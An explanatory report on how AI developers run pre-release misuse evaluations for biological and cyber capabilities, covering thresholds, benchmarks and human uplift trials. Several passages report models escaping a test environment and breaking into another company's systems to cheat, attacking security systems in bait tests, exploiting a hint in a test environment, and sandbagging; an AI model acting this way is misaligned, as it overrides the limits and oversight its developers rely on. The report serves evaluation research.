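# Pre-release misuse evaluations of AI models: how they work, what they miss and how to design them

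## What is a pre-release misuse evaluation, and what decisions rest on it?

A misuse evaluation tests whether an AI model could help a person cause serious harm, or whether the model's safeguards would stop that help. Developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before releasing a new model and use the results to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what restrictions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most tests concern cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind also tests for large-scale manipulation.

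A sound evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, what steps they would take, and which step the AI would make easier. A novice and a state-backed hacking group need very different help, so a test designed around one may reveal little about the risk from the other.

### Ability, safeguards and misbehaviour

There are two kinds of misuse evaluation. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when its safeguards don't get in the way. Ordinary versions of a model refuse many dangerous requests, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which is trained or configured not to refuse (some evaluators call it "railfree"). A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and account controls stop users from getting harmful help. Testers act as attackers and try "jailbreaks", which are inputs written to get around the model's refusals.

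Both differ from alignment tests, which check whether a model misbehaves on its own. Carter Musheno makes this distinction in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, noting that a model that obediently helps a malicious user is dangerous without being misaligned.

OpenAI ran all three kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and reports the results in *Path to Astra* (2026). In the capability evaluation, experts set the model to work on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws and built working attacks from them. In the safeguard evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the alignment test, OpenAI planted bait to see whether a model stuck on a hard task would attack the surrounding security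 systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Judging what an attacker would gain from Astra requires both the capability result and the refusal rate, while the bait test addresses the separate danger that a model will attack systems on its own initiative.

The two dangers can occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS recounts that the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI was measuring a capability, but the harm came from something the models did without being asked.

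### How developers test

Automated tests are the cheapest method. The model answers questions or attempts tasks, and software scores the results, so a developer can repeat the test on every new version. It would be irresponsible to test a model by having it help build a real weapon, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that they think need similar skills, such as explaining why a laboratory procedure failed. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that it treats as a sign of danger.

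In expert red-teaming, specialists such as biologists or professional hackers probe the model as an attacker would and judge whether its help is useful. This takes longer than running a fixed list of questions, and the verdict depends on who the experts are, but they can follow up on surprising answers.

Human uplift trials measure how much more people can do with a model than with the tools they already have. Researchers give one group the model and another group only the existing tools, such as internet search, and then compare what the two groups achieve. The difference is the uplift. These trials come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone cause harm, but they are slow and expensive, especially when participants have to work in a laboratory.

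The developer's staff usually run the automated tests, often using material that outside experts wrote. Contractors, universities, independent evaluators and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run some of the other tests. The developer then describes the tests and safeguards in a system card, a public report that accompanies the model.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer has said will trigger stronger safeguards or a delay. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers that have published such policies.

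OpenAI rates a model High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical when it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones, levels that the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets Critical Capability Levels for severe harm and, for weapons, adds a lower Tracked Capability Level for harm that is significant but not severe.

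| Developer and threshold | Ability that defines it | What a crossing calls for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Automating whole operations against reasonably defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Safeguards before release, and before large-scale internal use |
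| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devising new kinds of attack from a bare goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Filters, vetted exemptions, continuous jailbreak testing, security controls |
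| Anthropic, new weapons (CB-2) | Standing in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels (weapons, cyber, manipulation) | Enough uplift or manipulative ability to add expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case, meaning a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before external release |

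No single score determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. At OpenAI, staff compile the automated results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as red-teaming or a laboratory trial. The company's leadership makes the final decision. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, so the inquiry can end without deeper study.

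The consequences of crossing a threshold are less fixed than the table suggests. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace. OpenAI may relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when it judges how much risk its own would add. Crossing a threshold therefore commits a company to a process whose outcome depends partly on its competitors. Companies also face new legal requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate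 governance framework to show how its practices fit those in California and the European Union.

### A crossing in practice

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, and the company began to act before it was sure of that rating. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of ability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The Hugging Face break-in also contributed to the two-week pause, so the delay cannot be attributed to the Critical threshold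 alone.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model two days later. Some work on Astra had continued throughout. The framework allows this because the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. The most advanced cyber functions went to a small group of testers. Anthropic had earlier split a single model into two versions. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a general version that blocks high-risk biology and cyber tasks, and a version without those blocks for a few trusted partners. Evaluation results can thus shape the terms of a release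 as well as its date. GovAI's August 2026 survey, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, also gives them this role.

### From a score to a risk

All of these decisions rest on a chain of inference. A tester uses a score to infer a capability, the capability to infer uplift for a particular kind of person, and the uplift to infer a change in the risk of harm. Measurement specialists would ask about validity, which *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure. A score can be a valid measure of quiz performance and still be a poor guide to risk.

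Suppose a company has built a baking app, and someone worries that it will lead many more people to make wedding cakes at home. A tester gives the app a hundred quiz questions about baking, and it gets ninety-five right.

*From score to capability.* The score may overstate the app's ability because the app has already seen the quiz and its answers (contamination), or because the quiz asks for definitions when the hard part of baking is working out why the sponge sank. The score may also understate the app's ability if the tester allowed only one hurried attempt and no photographs of the sponge. An AI model may also recognise that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness), and it may deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

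*From capability to uplift.* Even if the app knows baking, a pastry chef gains nothing from it. A beginner with a good cookbook may gain a little or a lot, depending on whether they know what to ask.

*From uplift to risk.* A beginner with good advice still needs an oven, several tins, two free days and a reason to bake a wedding cake. Even a large uplift adds few cakes if hardly anyone wants to bake one, while a modest uplift could add many if thousands of people lacked only advice.

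How much uplift an evaluation finds depends on the task it tests and the baseline it uses. CSIS reports that in one study non-experts with a model were much more likely to write a feasible virology protocol than those with only the internet, while a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing the lab work. Developers also choose different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons suggests a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. A new model could show large uplift against any of these baselines but very little over what people can already download today.

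### Why a pass and a fail carry different weight

Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but failing shows only that it did not succeed under those conditions and with that much help. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

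Their best example is a test of whether models could exploit a common kind of memory error in software. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of cases. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them with repeated attempts. The gain came from better elicitation, which is the effort put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. In its own framework, OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

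A pass also needs careful interpretation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI was worried enough about contamination to build a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A perfect score also means the test is saturated and can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Even a genuine pass only proves ability at the proxy task, and evaluators still have to establish the rest of the chain.

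Barnett and Thiergart allow that when testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability, the failure can be useful evidence about misuse, because the only abilities that matter there are those a human attacker could draw out. The failure is informative if testers are better at this than attackers, a standard that Barnett and Thiergart thought the evaluations of 2024 did not meet. Testers do have advantages, such as helpful-only models and the chance to train a model further for the dangerous task, but they lose much of that lead if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. It is also much easier for testers to outdo an amateur than a state, so the same failed test can be fair evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about states.

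### The price of being wrong

A false negative occurs when testing leads a developer to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability that it has. The developer may then release the model with weak safeguards. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten controls once it notices the mistake. If the developer has published the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies they have downloaded.

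A false positive is the opposite mistake, in which the developer treats a model as dangerous when it would add little to the risk. This can hinder people doing legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow, pause or stop such work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Biologists face the same obstacle when a general-release model blocks work in their field. The loss can be substantial. According to CSIS, Hugging Face used AI after the July break-in to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Restrictions hinder defenders somewhat even when a rating is correct, but after a false positive they do so without making anyone safer.

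Developers try to soften the trade-off by giving vetted users fuller access. Anthropic limits direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals and organisations. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Vetting helps the researchers and defenders whom a company has approved, but others, such as a small hospital's security team that hasn't heard of the programme, get the blocked version.

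## How do developers test whether a model could help with biological weapons, and what do the scores show?

Developers worry that a model could help a beginner make an existing biological weapon or help an expert design a new one. OpenAI's High threshold concerns the beginner. Its Critical threshold for biology covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for beginners and experts, chosen according to a hypothesis about what stops each group today. For beginners, OpenAI thinks a main obstacle is learning to work in a laboratory, especially the "tacit knowledge" that scientists pick up through practice and seldom write down. For experts, it thinks the obstacles include coming up with ideas and designing new pathogens.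 If the hypothesis is wrong, even accurate scores could reveal little about the danger.

Inferring from an exam score that a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires many assumptions. Trials with people in a real laboratory require fewer, but developers have usually released better models by the time the results come out.

### Questions about laboratory work

The simplest tests measure what a model knows. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked successive models, and people with PhDs or similar experience, more than 280 open-ended biology questions. The experts scored 38%. Models first outscored them in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model's score was about 60% higher than theirs, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025.

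Knowing biology isn't enough to make a weapon, so OpenAI's tests for its High threshold focus on troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed. OpenAI built one of these tests, TroubleshootingBench, around procedures that a model can't look up. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) that they had used themselves, and they had to change several steps in any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions for each protocol, 156 in all, each describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. The model has to identify and correct the mistake in a short written answer.

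Twelve independent experts took the same test, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at their 80th percentile score, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%. With only twelve people, the 80th percentile falls near the third-best score, so a different group could have produced a noticeably different threshold.

TroubleshootingBench is one of four tests that OpenAI runs for the High threshold:

| Test | Format | Indicative threshold (from experts' answers) | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
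|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions, select every true statement | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short answers | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four results as above the threshold and, as a precaution, treats Astra as High in biology. Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test only if every refusal counts as a correct answer. OpenAI thinks this test and TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation and is considering retiring both.

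Astra's one failure was on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, which should be easier than TroubleshootingBench. ProtocolQA Open-Ended uses glaring errors in common published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses subtler errors in procedures that aren't online. The experts did worse on TroubleshootingBench, but Astra did better on it. The comparison is rough because different experts took the two tests, but it suggests that different tasks can be hard for people and for models, and that a model that outscores an expert on one test may lack other skills the expert has.

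Outside evaluators quote the Virology Capabilities Test more readily than the other tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, supplies the questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A respondent gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virology experts averaged about 22%, but because the test gives no partial credit, this doesn't mean they were ignorant of most of their subject.

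GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It did about as well on a revised version of the test that is harder to beat with shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain its lead over the experts. But it scored only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and it did worse than earlier models on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised biology. SecureBio judged the changes mixed, with no distinct step up in biological ability.

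An evaluator who infers danger from any of these scores has to assume that a beginner would describe the problem as well as the scientist who wrote the question did, and could then act on the answer. Steph Batalis, a biochemist who writes for the Georgetown research centre CSET, argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) that a model's ability to find errors added to a published protocol is not direct evidence that it can help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment. The question's writer knows which details matter and includes them, but a beginner looking at a dish of dead cells may not know what to report.

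### Agents that do the computer work

A model that answers short questions well may still fail to complete a long task, so developers also test agents, which are models that work through many steps using software tools. On the tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combine biology with programming, leading models match or exceed human experts. In the paper's laboratory test, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled pieces of DNA. A robot could replace some of the manual skill that a beginner lacks, but the beginner would still need access to one.

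SecureBio tests whether agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. OpenAI reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 78% and 107%, depending on the task, so on some tasks the agent's copy worked better than the original.

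Biosecurity researchers used to think that chatbots helped novices by making existing knowledge easier to get, while specialised biological models could help experts design more dangerous pathogens. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents make this division less clear, because they can operate the specialised models for a user who couldn't do so alone.

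Even so, a high agent score shows only that a model can do work on a computer. Whether that adds to the danger depends on whether computer work was holding anyone back, and on whether designs that look good on a screen also work in living cells. Reviewers can't always tell whether they will. One SecureBio test measures whether an agent could get past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to their orders. GPT-6 Astra's answer was the first SecureBio had seen earn full marks, but OpenAI reports that SecureBio's experts had concerns about its efficiency and reliability and weren't sure it would work in practice.

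One newer test comes closer to real laboratory work by simulating it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra design experiments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data in a simulation that used harmless organisms. The work would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers would have, and OpenAI hasn't yet decided what score would be concerning.

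### Predicting experiments that nobody has published

The tests for OpenAI's Critical threshold concern the design of new biological agents. Someone designing one has to predict how changes to it will affect its behaviour, and a model that predicts this well could save them a lot of trial and error. OpenAI has started to test models' predictions against unpublished laboratory results, so that a model can't have seen the answers in training.

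OpenAI had previously relied on two other tests, but retired them because of problems with each. The first, on DNA design, was marked by a second AI model, so a high score would have meant agreement with that model and not necessarily success in a real cell. OpenAI expected it to get harder over time to tell real improvement from imitation of the second model's mistakes. In the other test, on protein binding, some versions of Astra found a hint to the answer in the test environment.

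Three of the four current tests use unpublished data. One uses data from the company Velocity Bio on how 411 small changes to a well-studied human protein affected its function. The model receives the results for about half of the changes and predicts the rest, and OpenAI kept the best-known changes out of the half it has to predict. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Astra scored 0.40, up from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the better of the two results where OpenAI tested both the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra.

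| What the model predicts | Measure | Indicative threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus's shell assemble | Rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How small changes to a human protein affect its function | R² | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How readily certain animal viruses enter the cells of different mammals | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will appear next in viruses that infect bacteria, and in the DNA they evolve alongside | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

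Astra's scores were on the safe side of every threshold, and on the first and third tests they were close to Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical in biology.

The protein test should be easier than designing something new from scratch, because the model only has to predict the effect of one small change and is given half of the answers. OpenAI therefore argues that a poor result may indicate limited ability at the harder, more dangerous task. A failed test is usually weak evidence, but this argument is a reason to give these failures more weight.

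The thresholds are the weak part of the argument. OpenAI says they are difficult to set, and it based those for the three new tests on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI could compare Astra's troubleshooting score with those of scientists who had taken the same test, but it has no such comparison for the new tests. Nobody has shown that a model scoring 0.60 would be much more useful to a weapon designer than one scoring 0.40. A team with a large laboratory might also succeed with mediocre predictions, because it could test more candidates.

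For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added some tests of scientific creativity. One test, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, has the model estimate whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous new ideas with a railfree version of the model. Turner quotes their verdict that the model struggled to combine known biological concepts into new threats. This is only partly reassuring, because the experts had instructions to use minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge. The Critical threshold also concerns experts, who could supply some of the ideas themselves and ask much better questions.

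### What people achieve with a model's help

Unlike the tests described so far, uplift trials include the person who would misuse the model. Their results depend heavily on whether that person has to write something or make something.

UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for a virology procedure. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this would correspond to about 54% of the AI group, a success rate 2.7 times as high. UK AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It also had some AI-written protocols tested in a laboratory to check that the scale was realistic. A good score therefore means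 that the protocol could work if a competent person followed it.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on other computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), with up to 13 hours allowed on some problems. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

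Until recently there was very little evidence on whether any of this carries over to laboratory work. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants at most. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for instance, describes a pilot in which researchers observed how volunteers with no laboratory experience approached a common but complex task, using either ChatGPT o1 and the internet or the internet alone.

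Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest trial to date, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In summer 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus as a stand-in.

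Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

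The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other measures lean in AI's favour. When asked to keep cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. After seeing the low completion rates, they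 pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95% credible interval, the range in which their statistical model suggests the true figure probably lies, was 0.74 to 2.62.

This trial doesn't prove that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people did that even if AI had tripled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 73% chance of detecting it. The pooled estimate does, however, count against a very large effect. If AI had made these novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, the results would probably have looked quite different.

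### Why a good plan can fail in the laboratory

Someone can write a correct protocol without being able to carry it out. Hong and colleagues saw this happen in several ways. Some laboratory skills, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

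The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. On the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have spotted these errors or asked better follow-up questions. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

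The participants may not have used the models well. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to get help with a failed experiment. But people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. UK AISI, however, reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Neither finding shows what effect heavier use would have, because heavier users may have differed in other ways, such as how motivated they were or how much they were struggling.

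Laboratory projects also require a person to get through many stages. If a project has five stages and a novice has a 60% chance of getting through each one, they will finish about 8% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 70%, they will finish about 17% of the time. A modest improvement at every stage can therefore double the completion rate, but a trial of 153 people could miss the difference because both rates are low. The AI group's lead at 21 of the 22 steps therefore deserves attention, even though it didn't result in more completed projects within eight weeks.

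The trial's results may not hold for later models. The participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only from the 28th day. Better models might make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and agents can now do some of the computer work that the novices got wrong. People have also become more used to working with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

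However, a higher exam score alone doesn't show that the laboratory effect has grown. Models were already beating virologists on troubleshooting questions in 2025, and the novices who used such models still mostly failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test is compatible with either a large effect in the laboratory or one as modest as before. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models to find out.

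### Do these tests overstate the danger or understate it?

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed hundreds of papers for *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The review examines what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The evidence above gives reasons to think that evaluations could either overstate or understate that risk.

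One argument that the tests overstate the danger is that an attacker needs much more than advice. Even in the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't require anyone to combine the five tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to obtain the facilities and supplies and carry out the whole project without attracting attention. If around 94% of novices fail under these favourable conditions, with or without AI, a model that beats experts in an exam may add little to what a lone beginner can do. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion that Astra belongs in the High category.

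The opposite argument is that the trials have studied the wrong people. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices, and will come first. Someone with training already has the manual skills that most of the Boston volunteers lacked, and is more likely to notice when a model is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that even people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Eight weeks is also short compared with the time a determined group could spend on a weapon.

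These arguments concern different attackers, so they conflict less than they seem to. The evidence supports some scepticism about lone novices, at least with the models of 2025. Both laboratory studies described here recruited only novices, so there is much less evidence about trained people, who are the more worrying users of a highly capable model.

Much now depends on this second group, as Anthropic's recent judgements show. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for help with new weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic was also uncertain when it placed the later Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

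Such judgements are slow to repeat because Anthropic's evidence comes largely from people. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company used expert red-teaming and two uplift trials alongside its automated tests. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive evaluations, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Experts are scarce, and a developer can't assemble a new panel for every version of a model. It can run automated tests as often as it likes, but a sudden improvement in a model's ability to assist an expert might not change its score on any of them.

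## How do developers test for cyberoffence, and why can testers reach different verdicts?

Cyber tests can come much closer to the harmful act than biology tests, because they depend less on proxy tasks. A tester can set up an isolated machine with the same software a criminal would attack and tell the model to break in. A computer can often confirm within hours whether the attack worked, whereas the Boston laboratory trial took eight weeks. One danger is that the model gets out, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026.

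To cause serious harm, a criminal who breaks into a system also has to choose a victim, stay hidden and turn access into money or damage. In September 2026 Martin noted that software makers had issued patches at a record rate since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

### Four kinds of test

Isolated challenges test one skill at a time. In a typical one, known as "capture the flag", the tester hides a piece of text that the model can reach only by breaking in, and the model proves it succeeded by handing over the text. Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive skills, has a set of 22 narrow tasks called Atomic Challenges. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Narrow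 tasks leave out most of the planning in a real attack, because the model already knows what it has to break.

Exploit-development tests start from a known flaw, so they leave out the work of finding one, which may be the harder part. An exploit is a working attack that takes advantage of a flaw, and many flaws that crash a program are very hard to turn into one. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a program's source code, a description of a real flaw and an input that triggers it. The model has to build an exploit and use it to retrieve a flag. A second AI model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the attack used the intended flaw. Two human experts checked 58 of these verdicts and found that one AI judge had got them all right and another had got 56 right.

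Testers use simulated company networks, or cyber ranges, to see whether a model can carry out a whole attack. UK AISI builds ranges from connected machines and services that the model has to work through to reach a goal. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. UK AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a clumsy attack could score as well as a quiet one.

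Irregular's CyScenarioBench also tests long attacks. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%. The nine out of ten matters more if an attacker can retry unnoticed, while the 59% is a better guide if defenders would lock the attacker out after one failure.

The most realistic tests use real, current software in which nobody has planted a flaw. Some of it is "hardened", meaning that its makers or owners have added protections against attack. The model has to find an unknown flaw, called a zero-day, and build an exploit for it. Human experts supervise the attempt and check that the exploit works on the version people use. These tests take a lot of time and expertise, so testers can cover only a few targets. The tests also stop short of attacking a victim. Astra's browser exploit, for example, ran when the browser opened a particular file,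 so a criminal would still have to get someone to open it.

### What the scores for GPT-6 Astra mean

OpenAI tested Astra on an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks: 502 on ordinary programs, 181 on a browser's JavaScript engine and 186 on the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score as 42.4%, or about 368 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%, or about 263 tasks.

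A score like this doesn't mean that the model could attack 42.4% of flaws in the real world, because Wang and colleagues' main experiments turned off several protections that real software normally has. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the original 898 tasks without these protections, but only 45 of those when the researchers turned the protections back on. On the other hand, not every task has a known solution, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown and may be well below 100%.

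Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular sorts the challenges by how hard it expects them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
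| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on the three lower levels, so Irregular's predictions seem to be only a rough guide to which challenges are hard for models. The zeros on the Elite level are weaker evidence than they look, because that level has only seven challenges. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving each one, it would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

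### Why Irregular and OpenAI saw different things

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts, however, watched it break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two tests differed in several ways:

| | Irregular's FrontierCyber | OpenAI's expert-led tests |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 226 challenges on varied software and hardware | One browser and one operating system |
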